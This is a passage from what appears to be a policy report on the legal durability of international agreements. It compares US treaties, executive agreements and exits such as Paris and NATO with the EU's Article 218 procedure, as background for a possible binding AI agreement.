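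An AI agreement would probably not be self-executing, so courts would apply the implementing statute, which Congress could amend or repeal like any other law. That power would matter more than the last-in-time rule. A sole executive agreement is weaker still, because lower courts have held that it gives way to a statute on a subject within Congress's own powers, such as commerce, even if the statute came first.

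### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows what can happen when each new president can reverse the last one's decision. Countries adopted it in December 2015, and the US signed it on 22 April 2016. President Obama accepted it without seeking the Senate's consent, at a joint ceremony with Xi Jinping in Hangzhou on 3 September, and it entered into force on 4 November.

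According to the lawyer Michael Gerrard in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, Obama held that the Paris Agreement did not impose the kind of binding obligations that would require a Senate vote. Parties must submit emissions targets and report on them, but they have no legal duty to meet them. American negotiators had worked hard to avoid such a duty. On the last day of the talks, they discovered that the text said developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies, and insisted on changing the word to "should". Nevitt and Patel call the result a sole executive agreement, although Obama also relied on the earlier climate convention and on existing statutes such as the Clean Air Act.

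Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement and immediately stop carrying it out. The US told the UN in August that it intended to leave, according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*, but the agreement did not allow formal notice until three years after its entry into force. Trump's administration sent the notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019, and the exit took effect a year later, the day after the 2020 presidential election. The US therefore remained a party for more than three years after its government stopped trying to carry out the agreement.

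Joe Biden accepted the Paris Agreement again on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, in a one-sentence document, *Paris Climate Agreement* (2021). The US became a party again on 19 February (UN News, *Secretary-General welcomes US return to Paris Agreement on Climate Change*), 107 days after it had left.

Trump ordered a second US exit from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The US gave notice on 27 January, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *Paris Agreement* (2025), the official notification). At the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, an 18-member House delegation called for renewed cooperation, but the US remained outside the agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)).

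The US has been a party to the Paris Agreement for nearly nine of the ten years since it entered into force, which makes the commitment look more durable than it was. For most of Trump's first term, the US was a party in name only. Leaving was easy, but so was rejoining, since Biden needed no vote in Congress to reverse Trump's decision.

The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days in 2020–21. In a gap that long, the length of cyber task that AI models can complete would grow by about two-thirds at the faster of the UK AI Security Institute's two estimated rates. The effects of a gap in an AI agreement could also be harder to reverse, because a country can resume cutting emissions after a pause but may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model.

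### Leaving the climate convention, and coming back

The Paris Agreement operates under an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. In 1992, George H. W. Bush submitted the convention to the Senate, which approved it by voice vote without opposition. Trump kept the United States in the convention throughout his first term.

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the convention. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, so it was unclear whether the US would formally leave the convention. The government then gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), so the US is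 still a party as of December 2026. If the exit goes ahead, the US will be the first country to leave.

The US was already failing to comply before it withdrew. In Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith point out that in 2025 the US stopped attending key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions. They think formal withdrawal may make little practical difference while Trump is in office.

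The US withdrawal from the UN climate convention could matter a great deal to the next president, because a country must belong to the convention before it can join the Paris Agreement. The waiting periods are short, at 90 days for the convention and then 30 for Paris, so a president who took office in January 2029 could have the US back in both by May. It is less clear whether the president would first need 67 votes in the Senate.

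Biniaz and Galbraith argue that the Senate's 1992 consent is still in effect and that a future president could use it to rejoin. Nothing in the resolution limits the consent to one uninterrupted period of membership. Nevitt and Patel agree, and add that courts would probably be as reluctant to block a return as they have been to block exits. Scientific American reports that other legal experts believe the Senate's consent does not last forever once the US has left. Gerrard considers the question unsettled, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*.

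The comparison with dismissing officials supports a president's power to leave an agreement, but it weakens the case for rejoining without a new Senate vote. A president who fires a cabinet secretary cannot permanently reappoint that person unless the Senate votes again. But if the Senate's consent ended with membership, one president could cancel a two-thirds vote by sending a letter, and any later president who wanted to rejoin would have to win that vote again. The text of the 1992 resolution favours Biniaz and Galbraith, but no court has ruled on their argument.

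Congress could end the uncertainty by cancelling the 1992 consent, and Biniaz and Galbraith think the Senate could do so alone. A president unwilling to rely on the old consent could seek a new one, ask both houses to approve rejoining, or try to join by sole executive agreement. For a future AI treaty, the Senate could avoid this dispute by stating in its original resolution whether its consent would survive a withdrawal.

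### The 2023 law against leaving NATO

Congress has made one direct attempt to stop a president from withdrawing from a major treaty unilaterally. In December 2023, after years of work by senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, it added section 1250A to the annual defence bill. Under the section, the president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" the US from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The section also bars the use of federal money to support such a decision and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting.

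Trump may test the law. In April 2026, angry that allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, he said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

The executive branch already has a legal argument for ignoring the statute. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before the US could leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Trump's administration announced the US exit in May 2020 without waiting. That September the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because only the president may decide to leave a treaty. The same reasoning would presumably prevent Congress from requiring a vote before withdrawal. The opinion guides the executive branch, but courts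 do not have to follow it.

There is also a good case that Congress can limit a president's power to withdraw. Under Justice Jackson's test from the steel seizure case, a president's power is weakest when he or she acts against a statute, and Congress has constitutional powers over the armed forces and spending. The 2018 restatement found nothing to suggest that Congress could not limit withdrawals. The statute might also have satisfied Justice Powell, who wanted Congress to take a position before the courts stepped in.

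Someone would still have to bring the case, and the Supreme Court has made it difficult for individual members of Congress to sue over a loss of legislative power. The most likely challengers would be a whole chamber or someone whom the exit directly harmed. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the Vienna Convention, a withdrawal notice needs only the signature of the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, so other countries could treat an exit as valid even if an American court later found that the president had broken the law.

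Some members of Congress want a stronger law. In September 2026 Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House. The bill would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and would end any action to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). Leaving NATO takes a year from the date of notice, so the 30 days would run out long before the exit took effect. But a president who rejected the 2023 law as unconstitutional would probably reject this one on the same grounds.

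Congress could copy section 1250A for an AI agreement, and the new restriction might be easier to defend constitutionally than the NATO one. Limits on commercial AI training fall within Congress's power over commerce, whereas a president can argue that a military alliance is a matter for the commander-in-chief. Congress could also put the restriction in the law that approved the agreement, so a president who signed that law would accept the agreement and its exit rule together. The NATO restriction came 74 years after the Senate consented to the treaty. For an Article II treaty on AI, the Senate could make the exit rule a condition of its consent.

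Such a rule would still let a president abandon an agreement in practice. Section 1250A does not prevent a president from moving troops out of Europe or refusing to help an ally under attack. Similarly, a president who could not withdraw from an AI agreement could stop sharing test results or let inspections lapse, and the other side might then withdraw.

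## What the data show about how long US agreements last

A president can usually leave an Article II treaty as easily as an agreement that the president made alone, yet treaties have tended to last longer. Julian Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), studied 7,966 agreements that the US made between 1982 and 2012 and found that treaties were much less likely to end than executive agreements. This counts against Oona Hathaway's view that agreements approved by Congress create stronger commitments than treaties do.

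Scholars disagree about the cause of the difference. If the two-thirds vote itself makes agreements last longer, sending an AI agreement to the Senate would help protect it. But if presidents send the Senate only the kinds of agreement that would last anyway, the vote might not make an AI agreement any more durable.

### How Nyarko measured survival

The State Department lists the agreements that bind the US in its annual *Treaties in Force*. A companion guide identifies the agreements dropped since the previous year's list, and Nyarko counted each of these as having ended. The guide also gives a Senate document number for every agreement that a president submitted as a treaty, which allowed him to separate treaties from executive agreements. The end dates can be slightly late. For example, the START I arms treaty expired in December 2009 but was still on the 2010 list.

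About 5 percent of the agreements, or roughly 400, were treaties. By 2012 about a fifth of all the agreements had ended, after 7.3 years on average. That average is a poor measure of how long a typical agreement lasts, because it leaves out the four-fifths that were still in force.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, solves this problem by also counting the agreements still in force. Suppose the US signs five agreements in 2002 and a researcher checks them in 2012. Two have ended, after four and seven years, and three are still in force. Together the five have been in force for 4 + 7 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 41 years. Two endings in 41 years is a hazard rate of just under 5 percent, which is the chance that an agreement still in force will end in the coming year. An agreement has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years if the hazard rate is a steady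 5 percent, and an 86 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent.

Nyarko used a standard version called the Cox model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*βx*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate for an agreement of age *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate that can rise or fall as agreements get older. *x* is a characteristic, such as being a treaty (1) or not (0), and *β* measures its effect. A negative *β* for treaties means they are less likely to end. The model can include many characteristics, but it assumes that each one multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age.

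Nyarko's control variables included the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 categories), the partner country, divided government and the president's strength in the Senate. Nyarko measured that strength first by seats and then by a score that took account of how often each party's senators voted together. Treaties lasted significantly longer in every version of the model, and also in a second type of model designed for data collected once a year.

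An earlier draft of Nyarko's article estimates the risk of ending for a "typical" agreement, which in these data is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan. Over the 30 years of the study, such an agreement had a 14 percent chance of ending if it was a treaty and a 40 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. The draft's conclusion gives the chances as 15 and 50 percent, but these appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time and are always larger than the probability. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or 39 percent.

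A treaty's risk of ending was about 30 percent of an executive agreement's. Spread evenly over 30 years, the risk was roughly 0.5 percent a year for a treaty and 1.7 percent for an executive agreement. At those rates, the chance of ending within five years would be between 2 and 3 percent for a treaty and about 8 percent for an executive agreement. Most agreements of both kinds survived.

### Agreements that Congress authorised in advance

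*Treaties in Force* does not show whether an executive agreement rested on a statute or on the president's own powers. Sole executive agreements might have lowered the average for executive agreements, although they are only a small share of the total. To test this, Nyarko removed the shortest-lived executive agreements, up to a tenth of the total, as if all of them were sole executive agreements. Treaties still lasted longer. This was a demanding test because some sole executive agreements last for decades.

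Nyarko also used Hathaway's list of statutes to find agreements from 1982 to 2000 that Congress approved after they were negotiated. According to Harlan Cohen's *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko* (2019), these agreements may last about as long as treaties, while those authorised in advance tend to end sooner. The comparison is rough because Congress has approved few finished agreements by statute. But it is the most relevant one for a president deciding whether to send a finished AI agreement to the Senate as a treaty or to both houses for a majority vote, and it gives little reason to expect the treaty to last longer.

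There are two main explanations for why agreements authorised in advance have shorter lives. The first is that a president can make them with almost no political effort, because Congress has already voted, and so may use this route for promises that do not matter very much. The second is that officials can replace these agreements without going back to Congress, so they have less reason to write one that will last for decades. In that case, an agreement may end early because its replacement is ready.

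An agreement made under authority that Congress granted in advance can still be a long-term commitment. The current US-China nuclear cooperation agreement, which took effect after a waiting period in Congress, runs for 30 years.

### The Senate vote as a signal

Curtis Bradley (2019) points out that if presidents can choose a majority vote in Congress, it is puzzling that they ever seek a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In *The President and International Commitments*, the political scientist Lisa Martin (2003) argues that they seek the Senate vote because it is difficult to win. A foreign government cannot directly observe whether a president intends to keep a promise, but it can see how much effort the president is willing to put into making one.

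Suppose a president gains one point for each year an agreement lasts, but uses up five points' worth of time and favours to senators to win a two-thirds vote. A president who plans to keep the agreement for eight years would still gain three points from a treaty, while one who plans to break it after three years would lose two and so prefers an easier route. If only presidents who plan to keep an agreement seek the Senate's consent, a partner can trust a treaty more than an executive agreement. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of president make different choices.

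Martin's theory predicts that presidents will use treaties for their most valuable agreements, which justify the effort of winning Senate approval. A rival theory is that presidents use treaties when they have the votes in the Senate and executive agreements otherwise. Martin tested both theories on 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999. She estimated an agreement's value from the size and wealth of the partner's economy and from whether the agreement was multilateral. Value predicted whether presidents chose a treaty, but their support in the Senate did not.

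The result fits signalling, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that senators insist on voting on important agreements. It would count against Martin's theory if the Senate usually chose the treaty route, or if other governments did not care which route a president used. Edward Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, finds some evidence of both in three cases that supporters of the theory often cite:

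- In the SALT II nuclear talks of the 1970s, it was the US Senate, not the Soviet Union, that forced a change from a congressional-executive agreement to a treaty.
- Before the 2002 nuclear agreement with Russia, Moscow demanded a binding text, but it was American senators who demanded a treaty.
- The Philippines did want the US Senate to vote on a new agreement about American military bases. The US resisted, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the agreement.

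Swaine also doubts that other governments usually know which route a president will choose before they commit themselves, especially in negotiations among many countries.

Signalling theory also implies that treaties should outlast executive agreements by a wider margin when the Senate is harder to win over. In his draft, Nyarko split the agreements by the president's level of support in the Senate. A treaty's risk of ending was 27 percent of an executive agreement's when support was low (*β* = −1.315) and 31 percent when it was high (*β* = −1.171). The difference is small but in the predicted direction. Nyarko called the test preliminary because the president's party held between 45 and 55 seats for most of the period and a treaty always needed votes from both parties.

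A partner may learn little about the next president even from a convincing signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discusses the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A government sinks costs when it gives something up at the start, and it ties its hands when it ensures that breaking the promise would hurt it later. The effort of winning a Senate vote is mainly a sunk cost. It shows that the president who made the effort was serious, but a successor who made none can still withdraw. China might learn more from which senators voted for an AI agreement, since support from both parties would make it more likely that the next president also wanted to keep it.

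Nyarko suggests that treaties could signal a lasting commitment even if they took no more effort to approve than other agreements. He compares them to a child's "pinky promise", which friends trust because children usually keep such promises. If presidents reserve treaties for their lasting commitments, partners will come to expect treaties to last, and presidents will have a reason to protect that reputation. He also warns that signalling can be wasteful. Once partners expect a treaty from any serious president, presidents who use an easier route may look unreliable, and the effort spent on extra Senate campaigns could outweigh the benefit of the additional agreements.

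### Whether a short agreement is a weak one

Nyarko's controls leave out how long the parties meant an agreement to last, which is Barbara Koremenos's main objection in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019). Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the US made four successive agreements to supply surplus farm products to Taiwan, changing the products and quantities each time. Each agreement was temporary, but the cooperation lasted. A method that treats every expiry as a failure would make this relationship look unreliable.

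Koremenos argues that a time limit can make a serious commitment possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African countries expected their production to grow. They could accept the quotas because they could negotiate new ones when the agreement expired. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one.

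The 1962 coffee agreement was a treaty in the US, so it shows that a treaty can be both short and serious, but it does not explain why executive agreements end sooner. For that, Koremenos relies on a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the US. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term, and also far more likely to deal with conditions that were hard to predict, such as commodity prices. The sample is small, and it does not show how much of Nyarko's gap would disappear if he controlled for planned length. But it does show that planned length, which he left out, differs sharply between the two groups.

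The two arms agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, for example, can't show whether the Senate's vote made an agreement last longer, because only one of them had an end date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate approved, had no end date and lasted almost 30 years, far longer than the Interim Agreement, which both houses approved and which had a five-year term.

Nyarko argues in defence that an expiry date may itself be a sign of unreliability, because governments that doubt each other prefer short commitments. This is plausible, but as Swaine replies, it is unclear how often governments choose expiry dates for this reason, or which side has the doubts.

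Swaine also points out that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The US may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have agreed on something better. Only a US withdrawal reflects badly on American promises. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades while the parties ignore it.

Some agreements may also last longer because they require little. Koremenos suggests that the US can accept some human rights treaties indefinitely because their vague terms require few changes at home. Cohen notes that the Obama administration presented the UN disability convention as codifying existing US law. An AI agreement that committed both governments only to "responsible development" could easily outlast a strict limit on training runs, but it would do much less.

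### Would the same agreements have lasted anyway?

The most serious difficulty in applying Nyarko's result to AI is selection. In a hypothetical case, half of all agreements deal with temporary problems and end after ten years, while the other half deal with permanent problems and never end. If presidents sent only the second kind to the Senate, no treaty would ever end and many executive agreements would, but sending a temporary agreement to the Senate would not make it last longer.

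Some of Nyarko's controls reduce this selection problem. Controlling for subject avoids simply comparing long-lasting tax treaties with short-lived farm agreements. Controlling for partner country and the president's strength in the Senate makes it less likely that close allies or large majorities explain the gap. Adding the subject categories barely changed the result, so selection could explain the whole gap only if differences within subjects mattered more than differences between them.

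Some of the categories in Nyarko's draft are very broad, so the model could attribute to the Senate's vote a difference in durability that comes from what the agreements are for. The defence category, for example, puts NATO together with naval vessels, evacuations and military missions. A treaty admitting a country to NATO creates an alliance without an end date, while an agreement to lend a ship may end when the ship is returned.

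In other categories, nearly all the agreements take the same legal form, so there is little to compare. Treaties account for 94 percent of extradition agreements, probably because lawyers have long doubted whether a president can hand over a suspect under an executive agreement. Countries also need extradition arrangements permanently, and these agreements may last for that reason, whether or not the Senate approved them.

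Taylor describes Senate committee staff selecting in just this way, by picking treaties that could pass unanimously. If the Senate approves only treaties that nobody opposes, few future presidents will have a reason to leave them. Taylor finds it ironic that obscure matters can get the more durable form while the most important ones depend on who holds power.

Cohen suggests that urgency also affects which route presidents choose. They may be more willing to risk a vote in Congress on a low-priority agreement, and may act alone or use existing authority when they need an agreement to take effect quickly. An urgent AI agreement would then resemble those that usually become executive agreements. Moving it to the Senate would change the procedure, but the agreement would still be controversial and deal with a fast-changing technology.

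Nyarko found that treaties have lasted longer, but this does not establish that the same agreement would last longer as a treaty. He accepts that his controls cannot rule out hidden differences between the agreements. A better test would compare similar agreements that took different routes for reasons unrelated to how long they were likely to last, which cannot be done with his data.

### Security, technology and the years since 2012

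Security agreements are an important part of the sample, but very few are treaties (1 percent in defence). The estimate of how much longer treaties last is an average across all subjects, so the figures for a "typical" defence agreement largely reflect how long treaties on other subjects lasted. Nyarko puts arms limits and some weapons agreements in separate categories but gives no survival estimates for them.

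The data have no single category for technology. Satellites, space, telecommunications, nuclear energy and scientific cooperation each have a category, and the one for scientific cooperation includes subjects as different as technology transfer and weather stations. Many of these agreements promote cooperation rather than restraint, so arms control is a closer comparison for a limit on AI training, but the US has made few arms control agreements.

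The study also ends before several important exits. The US left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and later the Open Skies Treaty, New START has expired, and withdrawal from the climate convention is pending. The study would have counted all four as still in force, as they were in 2012. Adding four endings to roughly 400 treaties would hardly change the average, but three of the four concerned arms control or military transparency, the subjects closest to a binding AI agreement with China.

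According to Cohen, by 2019 the Trump administration had left or threatened to leave agreements of every legal form, including the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris Agreement, NAFTA and NATO. Senate approval did not stop a president who objected to an agreement's content from leaving or threatening to leave it. These cases do not show that the forms are equally durable, because some were only threats and the agreements differ in many other ways.

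No later study appears to have repeated Nyarko's comparison while controlling for planned length or using data from after 2012. A researcher could now do so with better material, using the State Department memos that Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith obtained to separate agreements that Congress had authorised from those that presidents made alone. The researcher could then check the texts for expiry dates and count a series of renewals as one commitment.

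## How the European Union approves an agreement

The European Union uses one basic procedure for nearly all its binding agreements, so it has no equivalent of a US president's choice between seeking the Senate's approval, seeking approval from both houses of Congress and acting alone. Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), one of the EU's two founding treaties, sets out the steps. The subject of an agreement affects how many governments must support it, whether the European Parliament can veto it, and whether national parliaments must also approve it.

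The EU has already taken one AI agreement through this procedure, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU and from the EU's Council, where the 27 member governments vote.

### From mandate to conclusion

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts by asking the Council for permission to negotiate. If the agreement mainly concerns foreign and security policy, the EU's High Representative for that policy asks instead. The Council can instruct the negotiator and appoint a committee of national officials to consult during the talks. For the AI convention, the Commission asked in August 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), and the Council agreed that November.

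Once negotiators have a text, the Council authorises signature. On 26 June 2024, the European Commission proposed that the EU sign the AI convention (*Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The Council agreed on 28 August in a written vote, without meeting. Twenty-four governments voted in favour and three abstained (Council of the EU, *End of written procedure*, 2024). The Commission signed for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September.

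Signing does not yet bind the EU to an agreement of this kind. The Commission must make another proposal, this time to conclude the agreement. The Council usually asks Parliament for its consent and then adopts the decision on conclusion. Finally, the EU deposits its instrument of ratification.

### Who can stop an agreement

The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. The Council must decide unanimously on association agreements, which create especially close ties with another country, and on agreements in fields where EU legislation needs unanimity. These fields include taxation, according to the Council of the EU's *International agreements*, and foreign and security policy, according to the Institute for Government's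 *UK–EU future relationship*.

Parliament can veto several kinds of agreement, including those with important effects on the EU budget and those that set up institutions for cooperation. It can also veto agreements in any field covered by the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council make law together. Most regulation of companies falls under that procedure, so Parliament could probably veto most civilian AI agreements. Parliament cannot amend the text, but its members can say in advance which changes would win their votes. On other subjects, the Council only has to consult Parliament, and it can set a deadline for the opinion and go ahead if none arrives. Parliament has no vote on an agreement that concerns only foreign and security policy.

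A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the treaties, which is far harder.

Parliament used this power in November 2014, when it voted to ask the Court for an opinion on an agreement, signed that June, to share airline passengers' data with Canada. In July 2017 the Court found that parts of the agreement violated rights to privacy and data protection, and the EU and Canada did not sign a replacement until October 2024. An AI agreement could face a similar challenge if inspectors needed access to personal data, or if an international tribunal could give binding interpretations of EU law, a role the Court guards closely.

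### The AI convention's 617 days

The EU took 617 days, about 20 months, to go from signing the AI convention to ratifying it, even though no court challenge delayed the process and no government tried to block the convention's conclusion.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares its proposal to conclude | 5 September 2024 to 3 June 2025 | 271 |
| Council agrees to ask for Parliament's consent | 3 June to 28 July 2025 | 55 |
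| Parliament considers the convention and consents | 28 July 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 226 |
| Council adopts its decision | 11 March to 21 April 2026 | 41 |
| EU deposits its ratification | 21 April to 15 May 2026 | 24 |

The longest wait was the 271 days for the Commission's proposal, without which the Council and Parliament had nothing to vote on. Article 218 sets no deadline for the proposal, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) gives no reason for the delay.

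A change of Commission probably explains part of the 271-day delay. When the EU signed, the outgoing Commission was in its last months. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness* reported that Virkkunen, who was to take over digital policy, was still a nominee answering Parliament's written questions in late October. But the new Commission took office on 1 December 2024, and 184 of the 271 days came after that.

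Legal drafting is a weak explanation for the rest, because governments had argued over national security and voting rights before signature and the Council had written the compromise into its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). The Commission's 2025 proposal repeats those passages almost word for word.

More likely, nobody was in a hurry. The EU already had its own AI law, the AI Act, and the Commission was busy implementing it. No other signatory had ratified the convention, so faster work in Brussels would not have brought it into force. If this is right, the delay is weak evidence of how the Commission would handle an agreement its leaders considered urgent.

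Parliament's 226 days included the summer break. Parliament appointed two members to lead its work on 12 September 2025, and its committees on the internal market and civil liberties approved the convention on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament consented six weeks later by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The political debate was over by the time the Council's 41 days began.

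The EU deposited its ratification at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would grow about twentyfold over 617 days at the faster of the UK AI Security Institute's two estimated rates.

### The convention's present status

The EU's ratification did not bring the convention into force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three required from members.

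The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. Fifteen of the others are members of the Council of Europe, including the UK, Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland. Switzerland was discussing ratification in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). If four more signatories, three of them Council members, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027 or slightly earlier.

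The US signed the convention on the first day, under Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. Given Donald Trump's opposition to global AI regulation, it is unlikely to do so before 2029. American negotiators still influenced the text. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but for private companies it can choose between applying the same obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", an option the US had wanted. The EU and Norway chose to apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures.

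The convention would not limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development, because it excludes national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

### Why the EU did not need 27 national ratifications

An agreement is "EU-only" if the EU joins it alone and "mixed" if its member states also join. Every member state must normally approve a mixed agreement under its own constitution, usually with a vote in parliament. The AI convention is EU-only because the Commission and the Council concluded that the EU had exclusive power to join it.

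Article 3(2) of the treaty gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. Otherwise, a member state could undermine those rules by promising something different to another country. The Court of Justice has held that an agreement can affect common rules if EU law already covers most of the same area.

The EU had just adopted such rules in the AI Act, which sets common requirements for selling and using AI systems across the EU. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works. Because the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, the Council also used Article 114 to conclude it, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Article 114 uses the ordinary legislative procedure, so the convention needed a qualified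 majority in the Council and Parliament could veto it, but member states did not have to ratify it.

Some governments disputed this reasoning. Portugal argued that the EU and its members share power over parts of the convention, because states must still respect human rights when they use AI for national security, which the AI Act does not cover. Italy pointed out that the AI Act needs national legislation before it can fully work, according to the Council of the EU's *Fin de la procédure écrite* (2025). Even so, all 27 governments voted in July 2025 to ask for Parliament's consent.

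Part of the dispute was about the EU's influence in the convention's Conference of the Parties, which will recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. If the EU joins without its member states, it might have only one vote there, the same as Andorra. The Council therefore wants the EU to have 27 votes. If the other parties refuse, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. All 27 could then still join, but after the EU was already bound.

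The Council was also careful not to set a precedent. It stated that officials should assess who has the power to conclude any future AI agreement "in light of the specific features of each such instrument".

The argument for the EU joining an agreement without its member states would be fairly strong if the agreement covered testing commercial models or reporting incidents, because the AI Act already covers the largest general-purpose models. It would be weaker for a cap on training runs, because the Act puts duties on companies that place such models on the market but does not cap training, and it exempts much research. In 2017 the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU can join an agreement alone even where it shares power with its members rather than holding exclusive power, if enough governments in the Council support this.

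An agreement on military AI would be much harder for the EU to join alone. The founding treaties make each member state solely responsible for its national security, and the EU makes foreign and defence policy by unanimity. France would be very unlikely to let a majority of other governments decide what AI its nuclear forces may use. An agreement that limited both companies and armed forces would therefore probably be mixed, with each member state making its own commitments on military matters.

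### Slow and fast mixed agreements

The EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) shows how slow a mixed agreement can be. Negotiations ran from 2009 to 2014. The Commission believed the EU could join alone, but in July 2016 it gave way to governments that wanted their national parliaments to vote.

A Belgian region had a veto over the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Belgium's federal government could not sign without the consent of the regional governments, and in October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused. The EU and Canada cancelled their signing summit. Wallonia gave way after winning several assurances, including a promise that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice to rule on the agreement's system for settling investors' claims. The EU and Canada signed on 30 October, and the Court approved the system in 2019.

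The European Parliament consented to CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254, with 33 abstentions. National ratification has been far slower. Cyprus's parliament rejected the agreement in 2020, and the French Senate did so in 2024. In 2025, more than eight years after signature, about ten member states had not ratified it.

Most of CETA had nevertheless applied since September 2017, less than 11 months after signature, because the Council had authorised provisional application. Provisional application excluded the investment provisions that needed national approval. Cyprus's vote did not stop it, because the Cypriot government never formally notified the EU that ratification had failed. Companies therefore got most of the trade deal's benefits early. In a mixed AI agreement, the provisions that had to wait would probably be the military ones, which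 other parties might care about most.

The Paris Agreement was also mixed, but the EU joined it 166 days after signing. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2016, seven weeks after the signing, and EU governments were at first expected to wait until all 28 member states had finished their own procedures. After the US and China joined in early September, the agreement looked likely to enter into force within weeks, and the EU, which had campaigned for it, risked attending the first meeting of the parties as an observer.

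On 30 September 2016, environment ministers agreed that the EU would ratify the Paris Agreement without waiting for every member state. Parliament consented four days later, by 610 votes to 38, with 31 abstentions. The EU and seven member states that were ready deposited their ratifications on 5 October, which helped the agreement pass its threshold for entry into force. The last member state, the Czech Republic, ratified a year later.

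Under Article 218, Parliament took 226 days to consent to the AI convention and four days to consent to the Paris Agreement. Its members had known the Paris text for almost ten months, so the four days understate the work involved, but they show that the law does not require most of the usual delay. The article also lets Parliament and the Council agree on a deadline for consent in urgent cases.

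The EU may not be able to repeat this for a mixed AI agreement. Ministers said in 2016 that their decision did not set a precedent. The Paris Agreement also let each party choose its own emissions target, so the EU could join early without committing a reluctant member state to much. EU ratification of a binding limit on military AI would have little effect until the member states with significant armed forces had ratified it too.

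### Provisional application and the bank-data vote

The Council can authorise provisional application when it authorises signature, without first asking for Parliament's consent. It authorised signature of the AI convention 63 days after the Commission's proposal. If an AI agreement allowed provisional application, EU duties to share test results or report incidents could therefore begin about two months after the Commission proposes signing, or sooner in an emergency.

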